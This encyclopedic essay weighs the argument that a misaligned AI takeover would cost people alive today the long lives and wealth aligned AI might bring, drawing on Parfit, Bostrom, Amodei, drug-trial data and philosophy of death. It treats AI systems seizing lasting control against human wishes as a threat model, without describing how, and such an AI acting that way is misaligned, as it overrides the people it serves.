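# Lost benefits to people alive today as a reason to prevent AI takeover

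## The argument and the two ways of counting it addresses

In an AI takeover, advanced artificial intelligence would gain lasting control over the world against people's wishes. How bad that would be depends partly on whose lives count. If only people alive today count, a takeover seems comparable to a terrible pandemic or a world war, with a very large death toll. It would be far worse than those if everyone who might live in later centuries also counts, because humanity could lose its whole future.

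People who care only about those now alive therefore seem to have no special reason to put takeover above other great disasters. According to the argument from lost benefits, they do have one. Advanced AI that did what people wanted might give those now alive much longer lives and great wealth. A takeover would deprive them of that prospect as well as the years they already expect, and even the survivors would lose something.

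### Terms

Aligned AI is advanced AI that reliably acts as the people it serves intend. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with aims of their own gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt (2025) guessed that a takeover would, in expectation, kill about half of the people alive at the time, with about a 25% chance of killing everyone. He was arguing against the view that a takeover would almost certainly leave no survivors.

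On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case for longtermism describes this approach as caring "about making lives good but not about making good lives". On an impersonal view, adding good lives makes the world better, so people who might never exist also count.

Person-affecting views tend to leave out future people, and Gustafsson and Kosonen explain why in *Prudential Longtermism*. What people do today changes who will exist later, because small disturbances spread and alter which children later generations conceive. A policy that makes the next century happier therefore mostly fills it with different people, rather than improving the lives of those who would otherwise have lived then. Philosophers dispute whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing.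 If it can't, almost the only people anyone can benefit are those already alive. There are several person-affecting views, but the one that matters most for this argument counts only existing people.

Longtermism is the view that the value of our acts depends mainly on their effects in the far future. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, argues for a strong form of longtermism on the grounds that an enormous number of people could exist in the future and that an event's importance does not depend on when it happens. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can accept the claim about timing and still reject the conclusion if nobody alive today will still be alive in the far future to gain or lose.

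### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard illustration of how far the two ways of counting diverge. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone can agree that these are in order from best to worst, but people disagree about which difference is greater. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

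Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive and that each has 40 years left on average. The war that kills 99% of them then destroys about 325 billion life-years, where one life-year is a year lived by one person. Killing the remaining 82 million people destroys about 3.3 billion more. For someone who counts only existing people, the step from peace to near-extinction is 99 times as large as the step from near-extinction to extinction.

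Parfit based his own answer on what those 82 million survivors make possible. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so extinction might cut off nearly all of human history. He noted that both classical utilitarians, who would mourn the lost happiness, and people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness but would mourn the lost science, art and moral progress, could agree with him on this basis.

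This reasoning assumes that the survivors would rebuild. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden 2023) examines that assumption with three models of how many children people have. Only the Malthusian model, in which natural resources limit the population, clearly supports a full recovery. In standard economic models, a war that destroyed people and capital in equal proportion would permanently reduce the population by that proportion. If so, the 99% war would also cost 99% of the people who would have lived later, and the step from peace to near-extinction would be the larger one on an impersonal view too. But the fertility patterns in the models would have to persist for a very long time, which is a strong assumption over a billion years.

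A misaligned takeover doesn't fit neatly into any of Parfit's three outcomes. It might kill fewer people than his smaller war and still leave the survivors unable to rebuild on their own terms, because the loss of control is lasting. An impersonal view can treat that as the loss of nearly everything, while a count of deaths among existing people would register no loss from a takeover that killed no one.

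### What the death toll alone supports

On a person-affecting view, the death toll alone is good reason to worry about extinction. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, multiplied 7.6 billion people by an average of 32.5 remaining years to estimate that 247 billion life-years were at stake. He then assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly by year, and that spending $1 billion a year would reduce this risk by a relative 1%. That came to about $9,200 per life-year saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. Lewis judged this good value compared with marginal health spending in rich countries but poor value compared with the best global health programmes.

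The result depends heavily on the guesses behind it. A commenter under the same post instead assumed a one-in-ten risk that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of research would cut that risk by a hundredth. Under those assumptions, saving a life costs $125. The commenter added that this left out any improvement that well-aligned AI might bring to the lives of the present generation. Lewis had likewise listed extremely long and happy lives for survivors among the things his own estimate ignored. The argument from lost benefits is an attempt to count these gains.

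A case that rests on people alive today also has a practical advantage. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley point out that if one prominent longtermist argument is sound, people alive today should accept enormous sacrifices to make existential catastrophe less likely. Democratic governments cannot use such an argument to guide policy. Shulman and Thornley hold that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports preventing catastrophes.

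### The four premises and the standard figures

The argument has four premises:

1. Aligned AI would give many living people far longer and richer lives.
2. Missing that counts as a loss to them.
3. A takeover takes it from them, even from survivors.
4. It is worth a great deal to each of them.

The conclusion is that a misaligned takeover would be much worse for people alive today than its death toll shows, so even someone who gives no weight to people not yet born has a strong reason to prevent one.

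All four premises are open to dispute. Ageing may prove harder to stop than optimists hope. One could argue that a person who never receives an extra thousand years misses out on a benefit but is not harmed. AI systems that seized power might still share good medicine with the people they ruled. And the nine-hundredth year of a life may be worth much less to the person than the fiftieth.

A common set of numbers makes it easier to see how much each premise matters. The standard figures are 8.2 billion people, with an average of 40 years left to live without advanced AI and 1,400 with aligned AI. The population figure is stipulated. The other two come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He got 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding.

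The 1,400-year figure is a life expectancy calculated from the mortality hazard, the chance of dying in a given year. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries face a hazard of about 0.07%. If medicine could keep everyone at that level permanently, life expectancy would be one divided by the hazard, or roughly 1,400 years (1 / 0.0007). Bostrom calls this conservative because very capable AI could also prevent many accidents and infections. Gustafsson and Kosonen started from the American death rate at age 30, 0.13%, and got about 770 years. Their figure leaves out wars and global catastrophes, which could lower it further. The standard figures are assumptions for working through examples, not forecasts.

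The lost benefits are the extra years and better living conditions that aligned AI would have given people alive today. The extra years alone come to 1,360 per person. The table compares counting only deaths, at 40 years each, with counting how far every person falls short of the 1,400 years they would have had with aligned AI. The table assumes that survivors live out their ordinary 40 years and receive none of the benefits.

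| Misaligned takeover that kills | Life-years lost, counting deaths only | Life-years lost, counting lost benefits too |
|---|---|---|
| everyone | 328 billion | 11.5 trillion |
| half of all people | 164 billion | 11.3 trillion |
| no one | 0 | 11.2 trillion |

If all four premises hold in full, the number of deaths hardly affects the total damage. A takeover that kills no one does 97% of the damage of one that kills everyone. This conclusion, which many readers will find hard to accept, follows from treating the benefits as certain, survivors as wholly excluded from them, and every year as equally valuable. Under the same assumptions, counting each death as a loss of 1,400 years instead of 32.5 would lower Lewis's cost per life-year from $9,200 to about $210.

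### Where the argument comes from

Bostrom had put forward the core of this reasoning more than twenty years earlier in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which was mainly concerned with the impersonal view. He argued that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a very small share of those possible lives. An existential catastrophe, which would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently ruin its prospects, would lose almost all of them. He estimated that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

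In the fourth section of the paper, Bostrom considered what changes if only people who exist, or who will exist anyway, can give us reasons to act. In practice that meant existing people, with an exception for fetuses and fertilized eggs. If none of them will live long enough to enjoy a technologically mature future, sudden extinction would deprive each of them of about 40 years of life. Bostrom called this a large disaster but put it "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian should take it very seriously but not let it override all other concerns.

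Bostrom then questioned this supposition, because researchers might learn to halt and reverse ageing within the lifetime of people now living. Given the poor record of technological forecasts, he thought it unwarranted to put the chance below, say, 1%, and even a small chance of an enormous good can be worth a great deal. He considered the objection that extra wealth soon stops making people happier, citing Bill Gates as someone not dramatically better off than many people of modest means. He replied that advanced technology might offer new ways to turn resources into well-being, by extending life and improving people's mental powers, and that it was far from clear that these would lose their value in the same way.

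The value of a 1% chance of life extension depends on how many years would be gained. Bostrom had in mind perhaps billions of subjective years. With the standard figures, a 1% chance of 1,360 extra years is worth 13.6 years, only a third of the 40 years a person would lose to extinction anyway. The lost benefits match those 40 years when the chance is about 3%, and at 50% they come to 680 years, 17 times as much. So if life extension adds only 1,360 years, the argument needs a real chance of success, though not a high one.

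Gustafsson and Kosonen found something similar when they asked whether a person's own far future could matter more to them than their near future. If anti-ageing medicine would raise life expectancy to 770 years when it works, the years beyond the next century outweigh the years within it once the chance of success passes 8%. Even if success were guaranteed, there would be less than eight times as many later years as earlier ones. Anti-ageing medicine alone therefore moves a person-affecting view towards longtermism, but leaves it well short of the overwhelming ratios that an impersonal view can produce.

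In 2003, Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should both avoid catastrophe and hurry. A catastrophe would take away people's remaining ordinary years as well as their chance of these benefits. But anyone who dies of old age before the technology arrives also loses the benefits, and humanity's survival does not make up for that loss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In the online discussion of the paper, he described the person-affecting stance as one possible part of a more complex view, so he does not claim that only existing people matter.

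### Three separate questions

It is easy to slide from the size of the loss to a conclusion about policy. Three questions need separate answers.

The table above gives one estimate of how much a takeover would harm existing people, based on generous assumptions. Weaker versions of the four premises would give smaller estimates.

An engineered pandemic that killed someone a year before aligned AI arrived would deprive that person of the same 1,400 years, so a large total does not show how takeover ranks among the risks from AI. Takeover stands out only to the extent that it also deprives its survivors of the benefits, which survivors of a pandemic might still receive.

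*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* sets out the usual argument for delaying AI to avoid a takeover, in which the harm to living people from waiting is negligible compared with the possible loss of all future generations. Someone who counts only the living can't make that comparison. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that research to make AI share human preferences is clearly good for people alive today, since it helps keep them alive and improve their lives. It also argues that a pause is worth much less on a view that gives full weight to AI's benefits for these people, because they must go without those benefits during the pause.

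## What aligned AI could give people alive today

Under the standard figures, each person gets 1,400 years with aligned AI. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, lived to 122. The 1,400 figure comes from a simple calculation about life without ageing and an assumption that aligned AI would make such a life possible in time for people alive today.

### Life expectancy without ageing

The 1,400-year estimate assumes that the annual risk of death stays at 0.07%. Bostrom chose that rate from a range of about 0.05% to 0.08% for healthy young adults, so the same method could give between 1,250 and 2,000 years.

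Lifespans would vary widely around these averages. At a 0.07% annual risk of death, about one person in ten would die within 150 years and half within about 990, while a minority would live for several thousand.

| Yearly chance of dying | Life expectancy | Chance of living another 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2,000 years | 61% |
| 0.07% | about 1,400 years | 50% |
| 0.13% | about 770 years | 27% |
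| 0.25% | 400 years | 8% |

Small differences in the hazard matter this much because, once ageing has stopped, nearly all deaths would come from accidents, infections, violence and suicide. Today, forty remaining years of life correspond to a hazard of 2.5% a year, and lowering it by 0.07 percentage points adds just over one year. Without ageing, the whole hazard would be 0.07% a year, and halving it would add another 1,400 years.

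Life expectancy could therefore be much higher than 1,400 years if AI also made the world safer, or much lower if wars and global catastrophes remained a danger. A 7% chance per century of dying in a war or catastrophe would cut it to about 700 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen cite philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction in the next hundred years. If that risk continued at the same rate, it would add about 0.18 percentage points to the annual risk of death and bring life expectancy down to about 400 years. That figure is pessimistic, because Ord's estimate includes the danger from AI itself, which would presumably have passed in a world with aligned AI. But anyone who expects to live for a thousand years has to assume that civilization will stay peaceful for about as long.

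### How AI would speed up medicine

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives a detailed account of how AI could get medicine to this point. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the matter. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. It would do the whole job of a biologist, including analysing data, designing experiments, directing people or laboratory robots to carry them out, and inventing new methods.

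Amodei argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year. Most of them are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, sometimes on small budgets, which suggests to him that talent is scarcer than money or luck. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so more talented researchers could pursue them in parallel. He concludes that AI could make them at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years.

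He doesn't expect a century of progress in a single year, because cells take time to grow, animal experiments take months, and human trials take even longer. But he thinks much of the delay in human trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, because measuring their effects takes a very large number of patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months because the vaccines worked so well.

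On this basis Amodei predicted an end to nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He noted that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. Once people live to about 150, he suggested, they might reach "escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to remaining life expectancy each year. He said there was no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

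The forecast is thus much more modest than the standard figures. Going from 75 years to 150 adds 75 years to a life, whereas the standard figures add 1,360, and only escape velocity or something like it would add that many. The forecast's deadline has also not passed, because its five to ten years begin when AI of the kind he described exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. Readers can already check how much of the work existing AI has sped up, and whether anyone has made progress against ageing itself.

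### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI has shortened the early stages of finding a drug. Canal 26's *La IA acelera la medicina* (2026) describes Mprosevir, a COVID-19 treatment that China's regulator has conditionally approved for adults with mild to moderate infections. Researchers at Westlake University and its partners used a chemical technique to screen about 49 billion compounds and found more than 100 promising ones. AI narrowed these to nine within days, and six of the nine proved highly active. The team then spent two years improving the chosen molecule. Getting from the first candidate to the end of the trials took three and a half years, which is fast, but AI saved the most time on a small part of the process.

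The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The FDA should decide on zasocitinib, the candidate closest to approval, in early 2027. People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and there is no agreed rule for how much of the work AI must do.

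The label fits rentosertib better. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says that AI designed the molecule and identified the protein it acts on, which nobody had previously linked to lung scarring. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients with this progressive lung-scarring disease to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Among the 18 who took 60 mg once a day, the amount of air they could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 ml, while it fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group.

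Those averages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals in AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* run from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo, so they overlap. The results on quality of life were largely inconclusive. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a larger, 52-week trial. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the trial is for 320 patients and is expected to end in late 2029. The doctor leading the trial thinks approval will take three to four years if all goes well.

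Insilico has also made a claim about ageing, based on blood samples from the earlier trial. It analysed them with six "ageing clocks", models that estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood. NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging* reports that patients on the drug came out roughly 2.6 to 6.2 years younger than those on the placebo, depending on the clock, with the strongest effect around the fourth week. The analysis covered only 42 people, all of them ill, in a trial that was not about ageing. Researchers also disagree about whether such clocks measure ageing. A drug that eases a serious lung disease might well change the proteins in a patient's blood without slowing ageing in anyone else.

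A more direct attempt to reverse ageing has only just entered human trials. In June 2026, Life Biosciences (2026) announced the first dose in a trial of ER-100, which Longevity.Technology's *FDA clears first human trial of epigenetic reprogramming therapy* describes as the first human test of partial reprogramming. The treatment switches on three genes that reset which other genes a cell uses, in the hope of making old cells work like young ones. The trial is for people with glaucoma or another optic nerve disease, and it mainly tests whether the treatment is safe. The company does not claim that AI designed ER-100.

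It is too early to tell whether AI produces drugs that are more likely to work. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, the first safety tests in people, well above the industry average. About 40% passed Phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works, a rate no better than usual. But PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a Phase II success rate of 45% for AI companies, compared with 29% for the whole industry. Both comparisons are based on few drugs. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate, mainly because too few have completed late-stage trials.

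Even the better pass rates would be a modest improvement. By the FDA's general figures, which AIAIAI.FYI reproduces, about 6 in 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. If AI raised the pass rates to 85% in Phase I and 45% in Phase II, and the Phase III rate stayed the same, about 10 in 100 would pass all three.

None of this refutes Amodei's forecast, since the drugs now in trials came from AI that was several years older and that scientists used as a tool, but it doesn't do much to confirm it either. The Nobel laureate chemist Michael Levitt told the Shanghai meeting where Ren spoke that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. If he is right, even very capable AI would have to wait for results from tests in people.

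### Reasons for doubt

Amodei describes a doubled lifespan as "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. He admits that the earlier gains came mostly from saving children, and demographers see this as a reason to expect much slower progress. According to the Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025), José Andrade and two colleagues used six forecasting methods to estimate how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. Between 1900 and 1938, each year's newborns could expect to live about five and a half months longer than those born the year before. For the later generations, the forecast gain is only two and a half to three and a half months, and none is forecast to live to 100 on average. Even if adult death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, the gains would remain below those of the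 early twentieth century.

Compressed progress alone seems unlikely to let people live to 150. If AI delivers what people would have achieved anyway in 100 years, and each year of ordinary progress adds about three months of life, people would gain 25 years. Even at the faster pace of the early twentieth century, they would gain only about 46. For people to reach 150, medicine would have to slow ageing itself, which it has never done.

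In Gizmodo's *Will Our Average Life Expectancy Ever Reach 100?*, the public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky says with confidence that no country will reach a life expectancy of 100 this century. He led a 2024 study of the longest-lived countries, which concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless someone finds a way to slow ageing. That condition matters here because AI is supposed to make slowing ageing possible. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), the biologist William Mair accepts the findings but points out that nobody was using treatments to slow ageing in the years the study covers. He says we can't tell from past death rates whether such treatments would work.

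Experiments on animals give some hope. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*, an essay in favour of life-extension research, notes that silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that animals have no fixed maximum lifespan, since several treatments postpone the diseases of old age and so extend both average and maximum lifespans. But living longer is not the same as ceasing to age, and worms differ greatly from people. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* mentions a report that the human body could not sustain itself beyond 120 to 150 years even under ideal conditions. If that limit held, Amodei's doubled lifespan would be about the most anyone could hope for.

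In *Escape Velocity*, the biologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) addressed the objection that medicine could lengthen life by only a modest amount, say 30%. He agreed with the bioethicist Leon Kass, who had replied that modest success in science tends to encourage people and often leads to far greater advances. On this view, today's patients need only a treatment that keeps them alive until the next one, rather than a cure for ageing. This makes a lifespan of 1,400 years easier to imagine, but it depends on a long series of successful treatments, each arriving in time.

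Treatments of this kind are particularly hard to test. A trial of a lung drug can measure breathing after a year, but one that tests whether people live longer may take decades. Mair says that finding out for certain whether eating less slows human ageing would take a study of hundreds of people over their whole lives, which researchers can't do. Amodei guesses that reliable biological markers of ageing are the most important thing still missing. The dispute over ageing clocks therefore has some practical importance. Without a clock that doctors can trust, it might take decades to show that even an effective treatment works, and many people now living would die in the meantime.

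Treatment may also come too late for people who are already old. Gustafsson and Kosonen cite a researcher who suspects that anti-ageing treatments may have to begin at a very young age. About half the people in the world are over 30, so a treatment that had to begin before then would exclude them. Amodei thinks Alzheimer's disease will be easier to prevent than to reverse. David Sinclair, a co-founder of Life Biosciences, is more optimistic about ageing in general. He says it comes largely from cells losing information about which genes to use, and that this can be reversed. The trial of ER-100 should provide some evidence, because optic nerve damage is normally permanent. Even if the treatment works in the eye, the rest of the body would still need treatment, and *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer biologist, is sceptical that anyone could reprogram a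 whole person without serious side effects.

### Abundance and who would receive it

The first premise also includes richer lives, which don't depend on a cure for ageing. Someone with 40 years left could spend them in much greater comfort. Amodei expects higher incomes, better crops, cleaner energy and cures for most mental illness. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, twice the rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the late twentieth century. If population stayed constant, that would raise output per person in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years, and to the present American level of $75,000 in about twenty.

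He is less sure of this than of the medical advances, because economies depend on governments and institutions that cleverness alone can't fix. Corruption is one obstacle, and automation may close off the route poor countries have taken to industrialise.

Alignment doesn't determine who benefits, because aligned AI does what the people it serves intend, and those people might be a handful of owners. If AI did most paid work, people who owned no part of it could no longer count on wages to buy what it produced. They would depend on taxes, public services or the owners' generosity. Amodei considers unequal wealth a harder problem than unequal access to medicine.

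Medicine may spread further than wealth, because markets tend to bring prices down and voters in rich democracies would demand treatments that added decades to their lives. For the poorest countries, Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would arrive within five to ten years. Some people would refuse treatment. Others might get it too late if their governments did not support the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposes, which would share the benefits of AI with other countries in return for their support and keep advanced chips from its rivals.

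Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country and people who help build the technology might gain more than others, but he doesn't examine this in his paper. The figure of 1,400 years for every living person therefore depends on political assumptions about who would benefit, as well as biological ones.

If only one billion people received life extension, they would gain 1.36 trillion years between them, more than four times the 328 billion that the whole world has left without it. So the total loss from a takeover could be huge even if most people would never have benefited. But the other 7.2 billion would have no extra years to lose. Unless they would have shared in the wealth, the argument from lost benefits would give them no personal reason to fear a takeover beyond the ordinary ones.

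### Chance, timing and share

The size of the lost benefits depends first on what aligned AI would achieve. The table compares a modest case from Bostrom, in which medicine adds 20 years of life but doesn't affect ageing, with the doubled lifespan and the two estimates for life without ageing. The last column multiplies the chance of success by the share of living people who would benefit, and shows how large that product must be for the expected gain to equal the 40 years that people have left anyway.

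| What aligned AI achieves | Extra years per person | Total for 8.2 billion people | Chance × share needed to match 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better medicine, ageing unchanged | 20 | 164 billion | out of reach |
| Lifespan doubled to 150 | 75 | 615 billion | 53% |
| Ageing stopped, 0.13% hazard | 730 | 6.0 trillion | 5.5% |
| Ageing stopped, 0.07% hazard | 1,360 | 11.2 trillion | 3% |

Stopping ageing matters far more than anything else in the table. With a 20% chance of success and half of all living people benefiting, the full 1,360 years would mean an average gain of 136 years per person, more than three times the years they already expect to have left. A lifespan of 150 would mean an average gain of seven and a half years. For someone who accepts Amodei's forecast but doubts escape velocity, the lost years are therefore at most roughly comparable to the ordinary death toll.

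The evidence doesn't establish how likely it is that ageing can be stopped. Nobody has yet shown that a treatment slows ageing in people, let alone halts it, and the demographers' forecasts extrapolate from medicine that wasn't designed to do either. Reasonable people can therefore choose very different probabilities, but justifying one below 3% would take better evidence than either side has.

The share of people who benefit also depends on timing, because they have to survive until the treatment reaches them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, if treatments took fifteen years to arrive, roughly 930 million people would die first, about 11% of everyone now alive. Most of them would be old or already ill, and a slow roll-out would add more deaths in poor countries.

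## Whose losses count, and compared with what

The second premise is that missing the benefits of aligned AI counts as a loss to people. Whether that is true depends on which people count and on what would have happened to them without the takeover. If treatments for ageing took fifteen years to arrive, nearly two billion children would be born in the meantime, at the present rate of roughly 130 million a year. They would lose as much as anyone from a takeover at the end of that period.

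### Existing, necessary and actual people

The strictest person-affecting view counts only people who are alive when someone makes a decision. If a takeover is expected in fifteen years, children born before then don't count today, but each counts fully once born. The takeover therefore looks worse as time passes, because more of its victims have been born. Gustafsson and Kosonen are slightly less strict, saying that we can benefit existing people and maybe those who will exist very soon, presumably because today's decisions come too late to change who those people will be.

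Another version counts only necessary people, meaning everyone who will exist whatever we choose. Who is necessary depends on the choice, so this version can give the two billion children full weight in one decision and almost none in another, even when both decisions concern the same takeover. Suppose that in fifteen years a powerful AI system is about to seize control and its engineers must decide whether to shut it down. The children will exist by then whatever the engineers decide, so they all count. But if a government is deciding today whether to slow AI development, hardly any of them count, because its policy would affect which children people conceive.

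A broader version counts everyone who ever exists. If a takeover kills everyone in fifteen years, the children born before it lose most of their lives, while those who would have been born later never exist and so lose nothing. This version rightly counts the children, but it is awkward as a guide to action because the government's choice partly determines who will exist. Different children will be born depending on whether the government slows AI development, so it can't know whose interests to consult until it has chosen.

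These differences affect the size of the loss less than one might expect. If the takeover killed everyone just as the treatments would have arrived, the 7.27 billion people still alive from today would each lose 1,400 years, or about 10.2 trillion life-years in total. Including the children adds about 2.7 trillion, roughly a quarter more. The addition would be larger if AI took longer to arrive.

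Asymmetric views can make a much bigger difference. They hold that creating a miserable life makes the world worse, but creating a happy one does not make it better. They appeal to people who think a couple has a strong reason not to conceive a child who would suffer terribly, but no duty to conceive one who would be happy. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that asymmetric views may lead to longtermism, because the far future could contain a lot of suffering.

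For someone with such a view, the benefits that living people lose still count, but they may not decide the question. Suppose that after a successful transition to aligned AI, ten billion people live at any one time for a million years, and one in a thousand of them is miserable. That is 10 trillion years of misery, close to the 11.5 trillion years that existing people would lose if a takeover killed everyone. If a miserable year is as bad as an ordinary year is good, and happy lives can't compensate for miserable ones, human extinction would be close to neutral. But a takeover after which AI systems created large numbers of suffering minds would be far worse than the losses to existing people alone.

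All of these views count people who are alive today, so we can argue from their losses without first settling what we owe to anyone else.

### Death as deprivation

The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought that death does not harm the person who dies, because good and bad lie in experience and the dead have none. If he was right, a person killed in a takeover is not harmed by missing the extra centuries of life, or even the 40 ordinary years.

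In *Death* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the modern reply, that death is bad because of what it takes away, even if being dead isn't unpleasant. He pointed out that we already accept that people can suffer misfortunes they don't notice. Friends may betray a man who never finds out, or a brain injury may leave an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant. We pity the adult, even though he doesn't mind his condition, because of the contrast between his life now and the life he could have had.

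Later writers turned this into a general account of what makes things good or bad for people, which compares a person's whole life with the life they would otherwise have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) gives the example of a sedative. It is good for a surgery patient because it prevents pain, even if it brings no pleasure, but bad for someone if it makes them sleep through a joyful occasion. If a woman dies painlessly at 25, and would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by five bad ones, her death is bad for her because those 30 years would have been good on balance. If they would have been bad on balance, her death is good for her.

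According to *Death's Distinctive Harm*, a consensus has formed around this deprivation account of why death is bad among those who think death can harm the person who dies, though they still disagree about who suffers the harm and when. The account applies to extra centuries in the same way as to ordinary decades. Mosakas (2025), in *Life Extension and the Badness of Death*, concludes that it gives people a reason to prefer some life extension to none, and a radical extension to a modest one, other things being equal. The added years only have to contain more good than bad, even if they are not as good as the earlier ones.

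It is harder to say when the loss happens. Suppose a takeover kills a woman in 2040 who would otherwise have been alive in 2900. One suggestion is that she suffers the loss in 2040, when the takeover ensures that she will never have those years. But a harm can come later than the event that causes it. An infection, for example, makes people worse off when they fall ill, which may be some time after they catch it. If we say instead that she is worse off in 2900, we have to explain how someone who no longer exists can be worse off.

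The simplest answer to when people suffer this loss is that it need not happen at any particular time. Nagel observed that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, though there was no moment at which this was so. Similarly, one possible life can contain less good than another even if there is no time at which the person is worse off. The argument from lost benefits requires only this comparison between whole lives.

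The comparison needs a person who exists in at least one of the two outcomes, and on most versions it needs the same person in both. Beethoven had no children, and Nagel thought this could not be a misfortune for the children he might have had. The philosopher Shelly Kagan found this troubling. A life of 50 years is worse than one of 90, and a life of one second is worse still, yet never existing is supposed to be no misfortune. Mosakas replies that never existing is different from having a very short life. Deprivation compares what a person has with what that same person could have had, and this comparison can't be made for someone who never exists. His reply gives the person-affecting view a principled reason to treat living people differently from possible ones. It doesn't show that possible people are unimportant, because an impersonal view can rank one outcome below another even if it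 is worse for no one.

Nagel saw a more serious difficulty, which bears directly on life extension. We may regard a death as a misfortune only when it takes away years the person could reasonably have hoped for. This would explain why most people think it was tragic that Keats died at 25 but not that Tolstoy died at 82. On this reasoning, missing a thousandth birthday is no more a misfortune for a human being than blindness is for a mole. Nagel was not convinced. He wrote that if people normally lived for a thousand years, dying at 80 would be a tragedy, so as things are it may just be a more common one. But he accepted that some possibilities must be too remote for missing them to be a misfortune.

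Aligned AI would make some remote possibilities less remote. In 1970 no one could say how a person then alive might reach the age of 1,400. If AI systems could develop the necessary medicine, a takeover might be the only thing preventing many people from living that long.

### One takeover, two baselines

In *Doing Harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) discuss the counterfactual comparative account, the best-known attempt to define harm by comparison. On this account, an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred. The size of the harm then depends on the baseline, which is the outcome we compare the event with.

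A person who dies in a takeover with 40 ordinary years left loses 40 years compared with a world that never built advanced AI, and 1,400 years compared with a world that built aligned AI. Neither figure is a mistake, because they measure the same death against different alternatives. Critics who call takeover a disaster on the scale of a pandemic and those who call it dozens of times worse may disagree only about which world to compare it with.

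On the counterfactual account, we can't choose the baseline freely. It is what would have happened without the takeover, which depends on how people would have avoided it. If engineers had found and corrected the fault in time, people might have gone on to get aligned AI, so preventing a takeover through successful alignment can save both their ordinary 40 years and the benefits of aligned AI. If governments had permanently banned advanced AI instead, people would have had only the 40 years.

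The 40-year figure is a simplification. Bostrom points out that a world without superintelligence would still face wars, engineered diseases and other dangers, perhaps growing ones. These could lower the figure. But if researchers would have learned to stop ageing without advanced AI, the baseline would be much higher than 40 years, and a takeover would take away that prospect too.

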